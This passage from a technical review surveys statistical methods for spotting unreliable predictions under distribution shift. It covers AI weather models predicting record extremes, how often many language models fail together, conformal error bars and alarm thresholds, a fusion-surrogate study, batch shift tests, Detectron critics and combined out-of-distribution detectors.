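| Outcome 10 degrees above normal | 5 | 10 |
| Forecast 6 degrees above normal | 6 | 6 |

On very hot days, the unpredictable part of the temperature also tends to be high. Forecasts therefore look too low if we select days by how hot they turned out to be, and the gap grows with the temperature. This bias does not appear if we select days by their forecast temperature.

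Testing only on extreme outcomes also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicts a record every day never misses one, and the test leaves out all the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues repeated their comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. HRES still did better, although the cases differed between models.

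### Probabilistic forecasts beyond the record

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes. They compared four AI systems that produce forecast ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast) with IFS-ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, over land in 2022. They took the historical records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021.

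Their main score for high extremes counts every case, whether or not a record fell:

∫_u^∞ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

Here u is the old record, x is the outcome and F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z. The term 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If the record stands, any probability assigned to values above u makes the score worse, which penalizes exaggerating the chance of a new record.

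Two days ahead, the four AI systems scored 18% to 34% better than IFS-ENS on heat and 34% to 41% better on cold. The researchers then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, using the standard deviation of the monthly extreme from year to year. The AI systems' advantage grew to 55% to 62% on heat and was 20% to 42% on cold. On wind records, three of the systems beat IFS-ENS by 16% to 19% at the original threshold, while the small GenCast was 29% worse. The advantages generally shrank for longer forecasts.

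IFS-ENS gave the most extreme heat records about eight times as much total probability as their actual frequency justified. The AI systems improved on it mainly by giving less probability to records that did not happen. On the extreme heat records that did happen, three of the four AI systems scored worse than IFS-ENS. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen gave these records only about two thirds of the total probability they should have had. The AI systems did better on the extreme cold records that did happen, where WeatherNext 2's average score was roughly half that of IFS-ENS.

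The evidence on the most extreme heat is limited. Only 28 combinations of place and time passed the higher threshold, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heat wave. Even if all 28 were independent events, a system that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of about 10%.

The choice of reference data also affects which model has the smallest errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the single forecasts for 2020 again, at a coarser resolution. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the truth, but HRES was best when the truth was its own analysis of current conditions. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. These results are good evidence against the idea that AI models are generally unable to forecast temperatures beyond the local record, but wind remains a weakness.

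These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues because an event that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang, Fischer and colleagues suggest that similar extremes in other regions may have helped. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this case in detail. The storms in Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, were stronger than any tropical cyclone in the edited training data.

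An ensemble can warn of a record-breaking event by giving it a substantial probability, but this does not warn that the forecast itself is unreliable. Van Velthoven and colleagues did not test whether a wide spread identified the forecasts that went wrong. The models that Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested gave single forecasts, so they had no spread to examine. Disagreement between those models might have provided a warning, but they tended to make errors on the same events.

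### How often all models fail together

Researchers often summarise shared errors by the correlation between each pair of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, with three or more models, these correlations do not determine how often all the models fail at once.

Suppose each of three models is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, and each pair is wrong together on 8. The correlation between the errors of any two models is (0.08 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.25. At least two patterns of error fit these numbers.

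| Number of models that are wrong | Cases in pattern A | Cases in pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 56 |
| Exactly one | 12 | 36 |
| Exactly two | 24 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 8 |

In pattern A, at least one model is always right, so the models disagree whenever one of them is wrong. In pattern B, all three models are wrong on 8 cases, and an alarm based on disagreement misses any of these where they give the same wrong answer. Pattern B is still better for majority voting, which is wrong on 8 cases compared with 24 in pattern A.

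Adding models does not help with cases that defeat all of them. Suppose a share π of cases defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability a. All m models then fail on a share

π + (1 − π)a^m

With π = 5% and a = 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of cases and ten models on just over 5%. Adding more models cannot bring this share below 5%.

Chen tested 67 language models from 21 developer families on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model (a Gaussian copula) fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. It predicted joint failures accurately for pairs of models, but underestimated them more as the group grew. Afrin and Shihab cite this result when they explain that their own analysis of correlated errors does not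 bound the risk of joint failure.

Counting is the only way to find out how often all the models fail together, and these joint failures are rare. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. This result is still consistent with a joint failure rate of about 3%. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions in the same collection, all the models failed on the same ten, although there had been no joint failures on the multiple-choice versions. With dozens of models choosing among a few options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck.

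## Alarm thresholds, batch tests and combined detectors

Even a score that ranks inputs well gives no warning until someone sets a threshold. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets thresholds and error bars from a sample of familiar cases. It guarantees how often these thresholds and error bars will fail, provided new cases come from the same source as the sample.

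### Calibrating error bars and alarms

Suppose a predictor f forecasts a number, and an engineer wants error bars that miss the true value at most 10% of the time. The engineer sets aside 99 labelled cases that played no part in training. In the simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, the score of each calibration case is the size of the predictor's error:

s_i = |y_i − f(x_i)|

The engineer sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the bound q, where

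k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of calibration cases, α is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. For a new input x, the error bar runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The guarantee comes from the new score's rank among all 100 scores, including itself. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true value lies inside the error bar when the new score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90% if there are no ties. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the error bars are then wider. The engineer needs at least nine calibration cases, because with eight the formula would use the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist.

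The same procedure can set an alarm threshold. If the 99 scores are detector scores for familiar inputs, an alarm that goes off above the 90th smallest score will flag 10% of new familiar inputs on average. Some of the robot detectors described earlier set their thresholds this way. The guarantee limits the rate of false alarms on familiar inputs, but not how many outside inputs the detector misses. If outside inputs are rare, most alarms may still be false.

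The guarantee is also only an average over all inputs. Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration cases are easy and nine are hard, and the error on a hard case is always larger than on an easy one. The bound equals the largest error among the easy cases, so it covers nearly every easy input and no hard one, for an average of about 90%. If half of the inputs in use are hard, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the guarantee no longer applies and only about half of the error bars will contain the true value.

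### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee if the engineer knows how the inputs have shifted. Each calibration case gets a weight w(x_i), the density of its input in use divided by its density in the calibration data. Its share of the total weight is

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x) + Σ_j w(x_j))

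where x is the new input. The new input's own share counts as an infinite error, because nobody knows its true error yet. The bound is the smallest score at which the shares add up to 90%.

In the example with hard and easy cases, hard inputs make up 1/11 of the calibration data but half of the inputs in use, so each hard input has a weight of 5.5 and each easy one 0.55. The bound rises to the eighth smallest of the nine hard errors if the new input is easy, and to the ninth if it is hard.

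Weighting makes the result less stable because a few cases then have a large influence on it. A common estimate of the effective number of calibration cases is (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 33 in this example, down from 99. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss of reliability as a drawback of the method.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. The *interval coverage*, the share of true values inside the error bars, averaged 90.2% on ordinary test data. It fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favour some inputs over others. With the true weights, it rose to 90.8% but varied more between repetitions.

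The engineer usually has to estimate the weights. A *domain classifier* can do this by learning to separate the calibration inputs from unlabelled new ones, which gives the density ratio as described earlier for trained detectors. The method also assumes a pure covariate shift.

Weighting fails when the calibration data contain nothing comparable to the new input. If 99 calibration cases have a weight of 1 each, any new input with a weight above 11 has more than 10% of the total, so its error bar is infinite. If the calibration inputs and the new inputs do not overlap, every new input has an infinite error bar.

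### A test on fusion simulations

In November 2026, Vakhshouri reported a test of these methods on fast predictors of plasma instabilities in tokamaks, fusion devices that confine hot plasma in a magnetic ring. Instabilities at the plasma's edge limit its pressure. Physics codes take minutes to hours to analyse one plasma configuration, while a learned *surrogate* takes milliseconds. Vakhshouri works at dataquanta, which is building such a surrogate and funded the study. For the main tests, Vakhshouri recorded the hypotheses and pass criteria before seeing any results, and the paper reports the hypotheses that failed.

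The main dataset has 38,879 simulated configurations that resemble those of the JET tokamak. Vakhshouri trained and calibrated five networks to predict how fast an instability grows, using the 70% of configurations with the lowest triangularity (a measure of how D-shaped the plasma is), and tested them on the rest. Interval coverage fell from 90.1% on familiar shapes to 85.3% on the new ones, narrowly missing the fall below 85% that Vakhshouri had predicted.

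Weighting with a domain classifier gave infinite error bars for 99.7% of the new shapes. Vakhshouri considers this correct because the calibration data contained no such shapes, but it doesn't help a physicist who needs an estimate. Under a milder shift, in which the calibration and test shapes overlapped, weighting raised coverage from 89.0% to 91.1%, with 7.7% of the error bars infinite. An infinite error bar always contains the true value, so it can raise coverage without giving the user any useful information.

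Running the physics code on a few new shapes and recalibrating on the results worked better.

| New shapes used for calibration | Average coverage | Half-width of the error bar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.055 |
| 30 | 90.3% | 0.026 |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.024 |

The half-width on familiar data was 0.016. These figures are averages over many random choices of calibration cases. In the worst 5% of the choices of 30 cases, coverage fell to about 82%. The engineer has to choose the cases at random, because the cases on which the ensemble disagrees most are not exchangeable with the others and cannot calibrate the error bars.

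Vakhshouri also tested two alarms, one based on the spread of the five networks' predictions and the other on an input's distance from the training data. The threshold for each was the 99th percentile of its scores on familiar calibration cases. Distance detected new shapes only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73.

The spread had an AUROC of only 0.63 for detecting new shapes but 0.86 for detecting the surrogate's misses, the cases where the true value fell outside the error bar. Of the cases it flagged, 92% were misses, but it flagged only 2% of the new shapes, so most misses went unflagged. A detector that ranks cases well is still of little use if its threshold is too high, and a threshold based only on familiar cases may be far from the best one for catching errors.

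The distance alarm flagged 22% of the new shapes, and the distance and spread alarms together flagged 22.7%. If the physics code handled the flagged shapes, coverage on the rest would be 92.5%. Out of 10,000 new shapes, the error bars would miss about 1,470 true values. The two alarms would flag 2,270 shapes, including about 890 of the misses, and leave 580 misses among the other 7,730. The spread alarm alone would catch only about 180 misses, so most of the 890 would be caught only by the distance alarm. Vakhshouri had not preregistered this analysis, and it covers only one kind of shift, so the 92.5% is weaker evidence than the fall in coverage.

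Coverage also varied with the growth rate. With a single bound for all familiar cases, coverage was 95.0% near the edge of stability but only 78.4% for the fastest-growing instabilities. Calibrating separately for different ranges of the predicted growth rate raised the latter to 88.4%.

An earlier conference abstract reported a rank correlation of 0.69 between an ensemble's spread and its error. Vakhshouri withdrew this number after finding that one network had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. With every network fully trained, the correlation on familiar cases was about zero.

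A small test on configurations from real tokamaks used another surrogate, trained with a different physics code on essentially one plasma configuration and four from real machines. The spread alarm flagged the configurations from all three tokamaks that were absent from training (JET, NSTX and ITER) and none of the three training configurations in the test. The JET warning was valuable because the surrogate predicted a growth rate of 0.11, while the physics code gave 1.81. But with only three new machines tested, the result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%. The distance alarm flagged all six configurations, so it did not distinguish the familiar machines from the new ones.

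In the surrogate trained on JET-like simulations, disagreement between the five networks flagged an input that a simpler check missed. The input was a configuration from the DIII-D tokamak whose overall quantities, such as field and current, were all within their training ranges. The networks disagreed by more than the threshold because the pressure was more concentrated at the centre of the plasma than in the training data.

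### What a batch can reveal

These alarms all test one input at a time, but some shifts can't be detected from any single input. Suppose half the photographs a cat-and-dog classifier normally receives show cats. The expected number of cats in a batch of 100 is then 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A batch with 80 cats is six standard deviations above that, which is very unusual even though every photograph in it is familiar.

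This is a *label shift*, in which the frequencies of the classes change but the appearance of each class does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to detect and measure it from a classifier's outputs, even if the classifier is inaccurate. Suppose it labels 90% of cats and 20% of dogs as "cat". If it labels 69% of a new batch as "cat", the share of cats, c, must satisfy

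0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.69

so c is 70%. The method works as long as the classifier's *confusion matrix*, the table of how often it gives each label to each class, is invertible. If it labelled cats and dogs as "cat" equally often, its outputs would contain no information about the share of cats. For an engineer who knows the change in class frequencies, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to weight conformal error bars for a label shift as well.

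Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that tests on classifier outputs also detect many other shifts. For each class, they compared the distribution of the classifier's probabilities on the new batch with that on familiar images, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Ten classes give ten chances of a false alarm, so they used a significance level of 0.5% for each test to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.

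On simulated shifts in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, this method detected 19% of the shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. Another method trains a domain classifier on half of the familiar and new images and tests whether it can tell familiar from new in the other half better than chance. It detected only 1% of the shifts with 10 images and 21% with 100, probably because the classifier had too few images to train on. Batch tests are also weak when only a few inputs have changed. With 100 images, the method based on classifier outputs detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image but 25% of those that affected one image in ten.

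A shift that a batch test detects may be harmless. One test detected a shift between photographs of objects from one range of angles and photographs of the same objects from the other side, but the predictor was just as accurate on the new photographs. The tests also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes slant slightly differently. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift does harm by having a person label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measuring the predictor's accuracy on them.

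### Critics trained to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the *Detectron*, a method for detecting harmful shifts without new labels. It trains new classifiers, called critics in later work, to disagree with the predictor on the new batch while still giving the right answers on the training data, rather than relying on ensemble members happening to disagree. Disagreeing this way should be difficult if the training data determine the answers for the new inputs, so if it is easy, the predictor's answers on the batch have little support from its training.

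The critics have the same design as the predictor. In training, disagreeing with the predictor on one of the N new inputs counts 1/(N + 1) as much as classifying one training example correctly, so disagreeing on the whole batch counts less than one correct training example. The first critic is trained to disagree on every new input, and each later one, up to a total of five, is trained to disagree on the inputs where the earlier ones still agree with the predictor. The test statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one critic disagrees. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this share when the whole procedure is repeated on 100 batches of familiar data. A variant uses the entropy of the average prediction of the critics and the predictor.

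The table shows how often each method detected a shift when its false alarm rate was 5%, with 10 inputs and with 50. The shifts were a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 photographs, tissue slides from other hospitals, and heart patients from other health systems.

| Method | Photographs | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
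| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% / 74% | 10% / 13% | 2% / 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

The Detectron's advantage was largest for tissue slides, where ten images were nearly always enough. On ten photographs, it did only slightly better than an ordinary ensemble's entropy, a difference within the margin of error. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) still chose the Detectron for batches of fewer than 100 inputs.

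The method requires training several critics for each batch, and critics trained too long learn to disagree on familiar batches as well. It can also miss a harmful shift if the predictor's design is too limited, because the critics share that design and may be unable to produce a different answer. Disagreement shows only that the training data allow a different answer, so the predictor may still be right.

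A flaw in the Detectron's training loss came to light in December 2025. If y is the predictor's label, p_c is the critic's probability for class c and K is the number of classes, the loss for disagreeing is

−(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{c≠y} ln p_c

This loss is lowest when the critic divides its probability equally among all the other classes. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, minimising it may not produce the most disagreement. Suppose there are five classes, similar inputs occur in both the training data and the new batch, and the incentive to agree on them is half as strong as the incentive to disagree. The critic should then disagree, but the best probabilities under this loss are 1/3 for the predictor's label and 1/6 for each of the other four, so the critic still returns the predictor's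 label.

Marchant and colleagues replace the loss with −ln(1 − p_y), which penalises only the probability of the predictor's label. In the example, that probability is still 1/3, but the critic can now put the other 2/3 on a single class, which it then returns. An even split gives the same loss, so the new loss allows disagreement here but doesn't require it. In a test with five levels of heart disease, the new loss raised the AUROC for detecting the shift from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. With two classes the losses are identical, so the flaw does not affect the table's heart-disease results, which used two classes.

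Critics can also give a rough upper limit on the predictor's error rate on new data. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the critic's rate of disagreement with the predictor on new data minus its rate on familiar data. If the predictor errs on 5% of familiar inputs and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar and 22% of new inputs, the discrepancy is 20 percentage points. The error rate on the new data should then be at most about 25%, plus a correction for sample size. This bound holds only if the true labels differ from the predictor's by no more than the critic's do, so a critic that disagrees too little can make the bound too low. In Marchant and colleagues' tests, the new loss produced the most disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. At strict confidence levels, the true error still exceeded the bound more often than it should have.

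### Combining detectors

Different detectors miss different inputs, so an engineer may want to use several. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any detector does, as with the two fusion alarms. False alarms can then add up. The two fusion alarms each flagged about 1% of familiar cases, and together they flagged 1.9%. Requiring all the detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. A third option is to combine the scores into one and calibrate a single threshold.

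In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest to combine 19 scores for classifiers that identify species in photographs. The scores included MSP, distances to similar training images, and the disagreement between the classifier's label and the labels of the nearest training images. The table shows the share of each group that the method flagged when it rejected 1% of correctly classified familiar images.

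| Classifier and images to detect | MSP | COOD |
|---|---|---|
| 8,142 species; images without organisms | 54.3% | 83.3% |
| Norwegian vertebrates; images without organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |
| Norwegian vertebrates; other Norwegian organisms | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Norwegian vertebrates; foreign vertebrates | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| 8,142 species; confident and serious errors on familiar images | 0% | 0% |
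| 8,142 species; other errors on familiar images | 12.2% | 11.9% |

The combination detected many more outside images, even those of closely related species, but it did not help with the errors of the 8,142-species classifier. It was somewhat better at finding confident errors by the other classifiers. The random forest needs outside images for training, and Hogeweg and colleagues took its training and test images from the same outside collections, so their results don't show how well the combination would detect kinds of outside images it was not trained on.

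Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, combined scores without using outside images. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the scores of correctly classified ImageNet images, so an input is suspicious if its combination of scores is unusual, even if each score is ordinary. They tested this method on BROAD, a benchmark with five kinds of shift. The table compares its AUROCs with those of three single scores, all for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. The two distance scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

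| Shift | MSP | Distance, last layer | Distance, all layers | Mixture of eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.892 | 0.950 |
| Images altered to fool a classifier | 0.585 | 0.748 | 0.856 | 0.827 |
| Computer-generated images | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.725 | 0.785 |
| Noise, blur, snow or brightness | 0.786 | 0.833 | 0.956 | 0.928 |
| Objects from several known classes | 0.719 | 0.634 | 0.261 | 0.733 |
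| Average | 0.729 | 0.776 | 0.738 | 0.844 |

On average, the mixture beat the best single score, the last-layer distance, by 0.068. On three of the five shifts, some single score did better than the mixture, but an engineer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't choose that score in advance. The distance over all layers was the best score for altered and corrupted images but much worse than chance for images with several objects.

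The benefit was smaller with a ResNet-50, where the best mixture averaged 0.739 and the best single score 0.719. The gain of 4.04 percentage points given in the paper's text is over a weaker single score. Computing all the scores can take up to about 14 times as long as running the classifier. A faster mixture of five scores added at most 25% to the running time and still averaged 0.827 with the vision transformer.

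Li and colleagues had less success with a simpler combination, the sum of the normalised MSP and a normalised feature distance. It detected textures better for some models but had no clear advantage over the separate scores on wildlife photographs or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate method that also combines features and logits, was not consistently better either. Both parts of these hybrids depend on the same classifier's features, so neither part helps when those features are the same for familiar and unfamiliar images.
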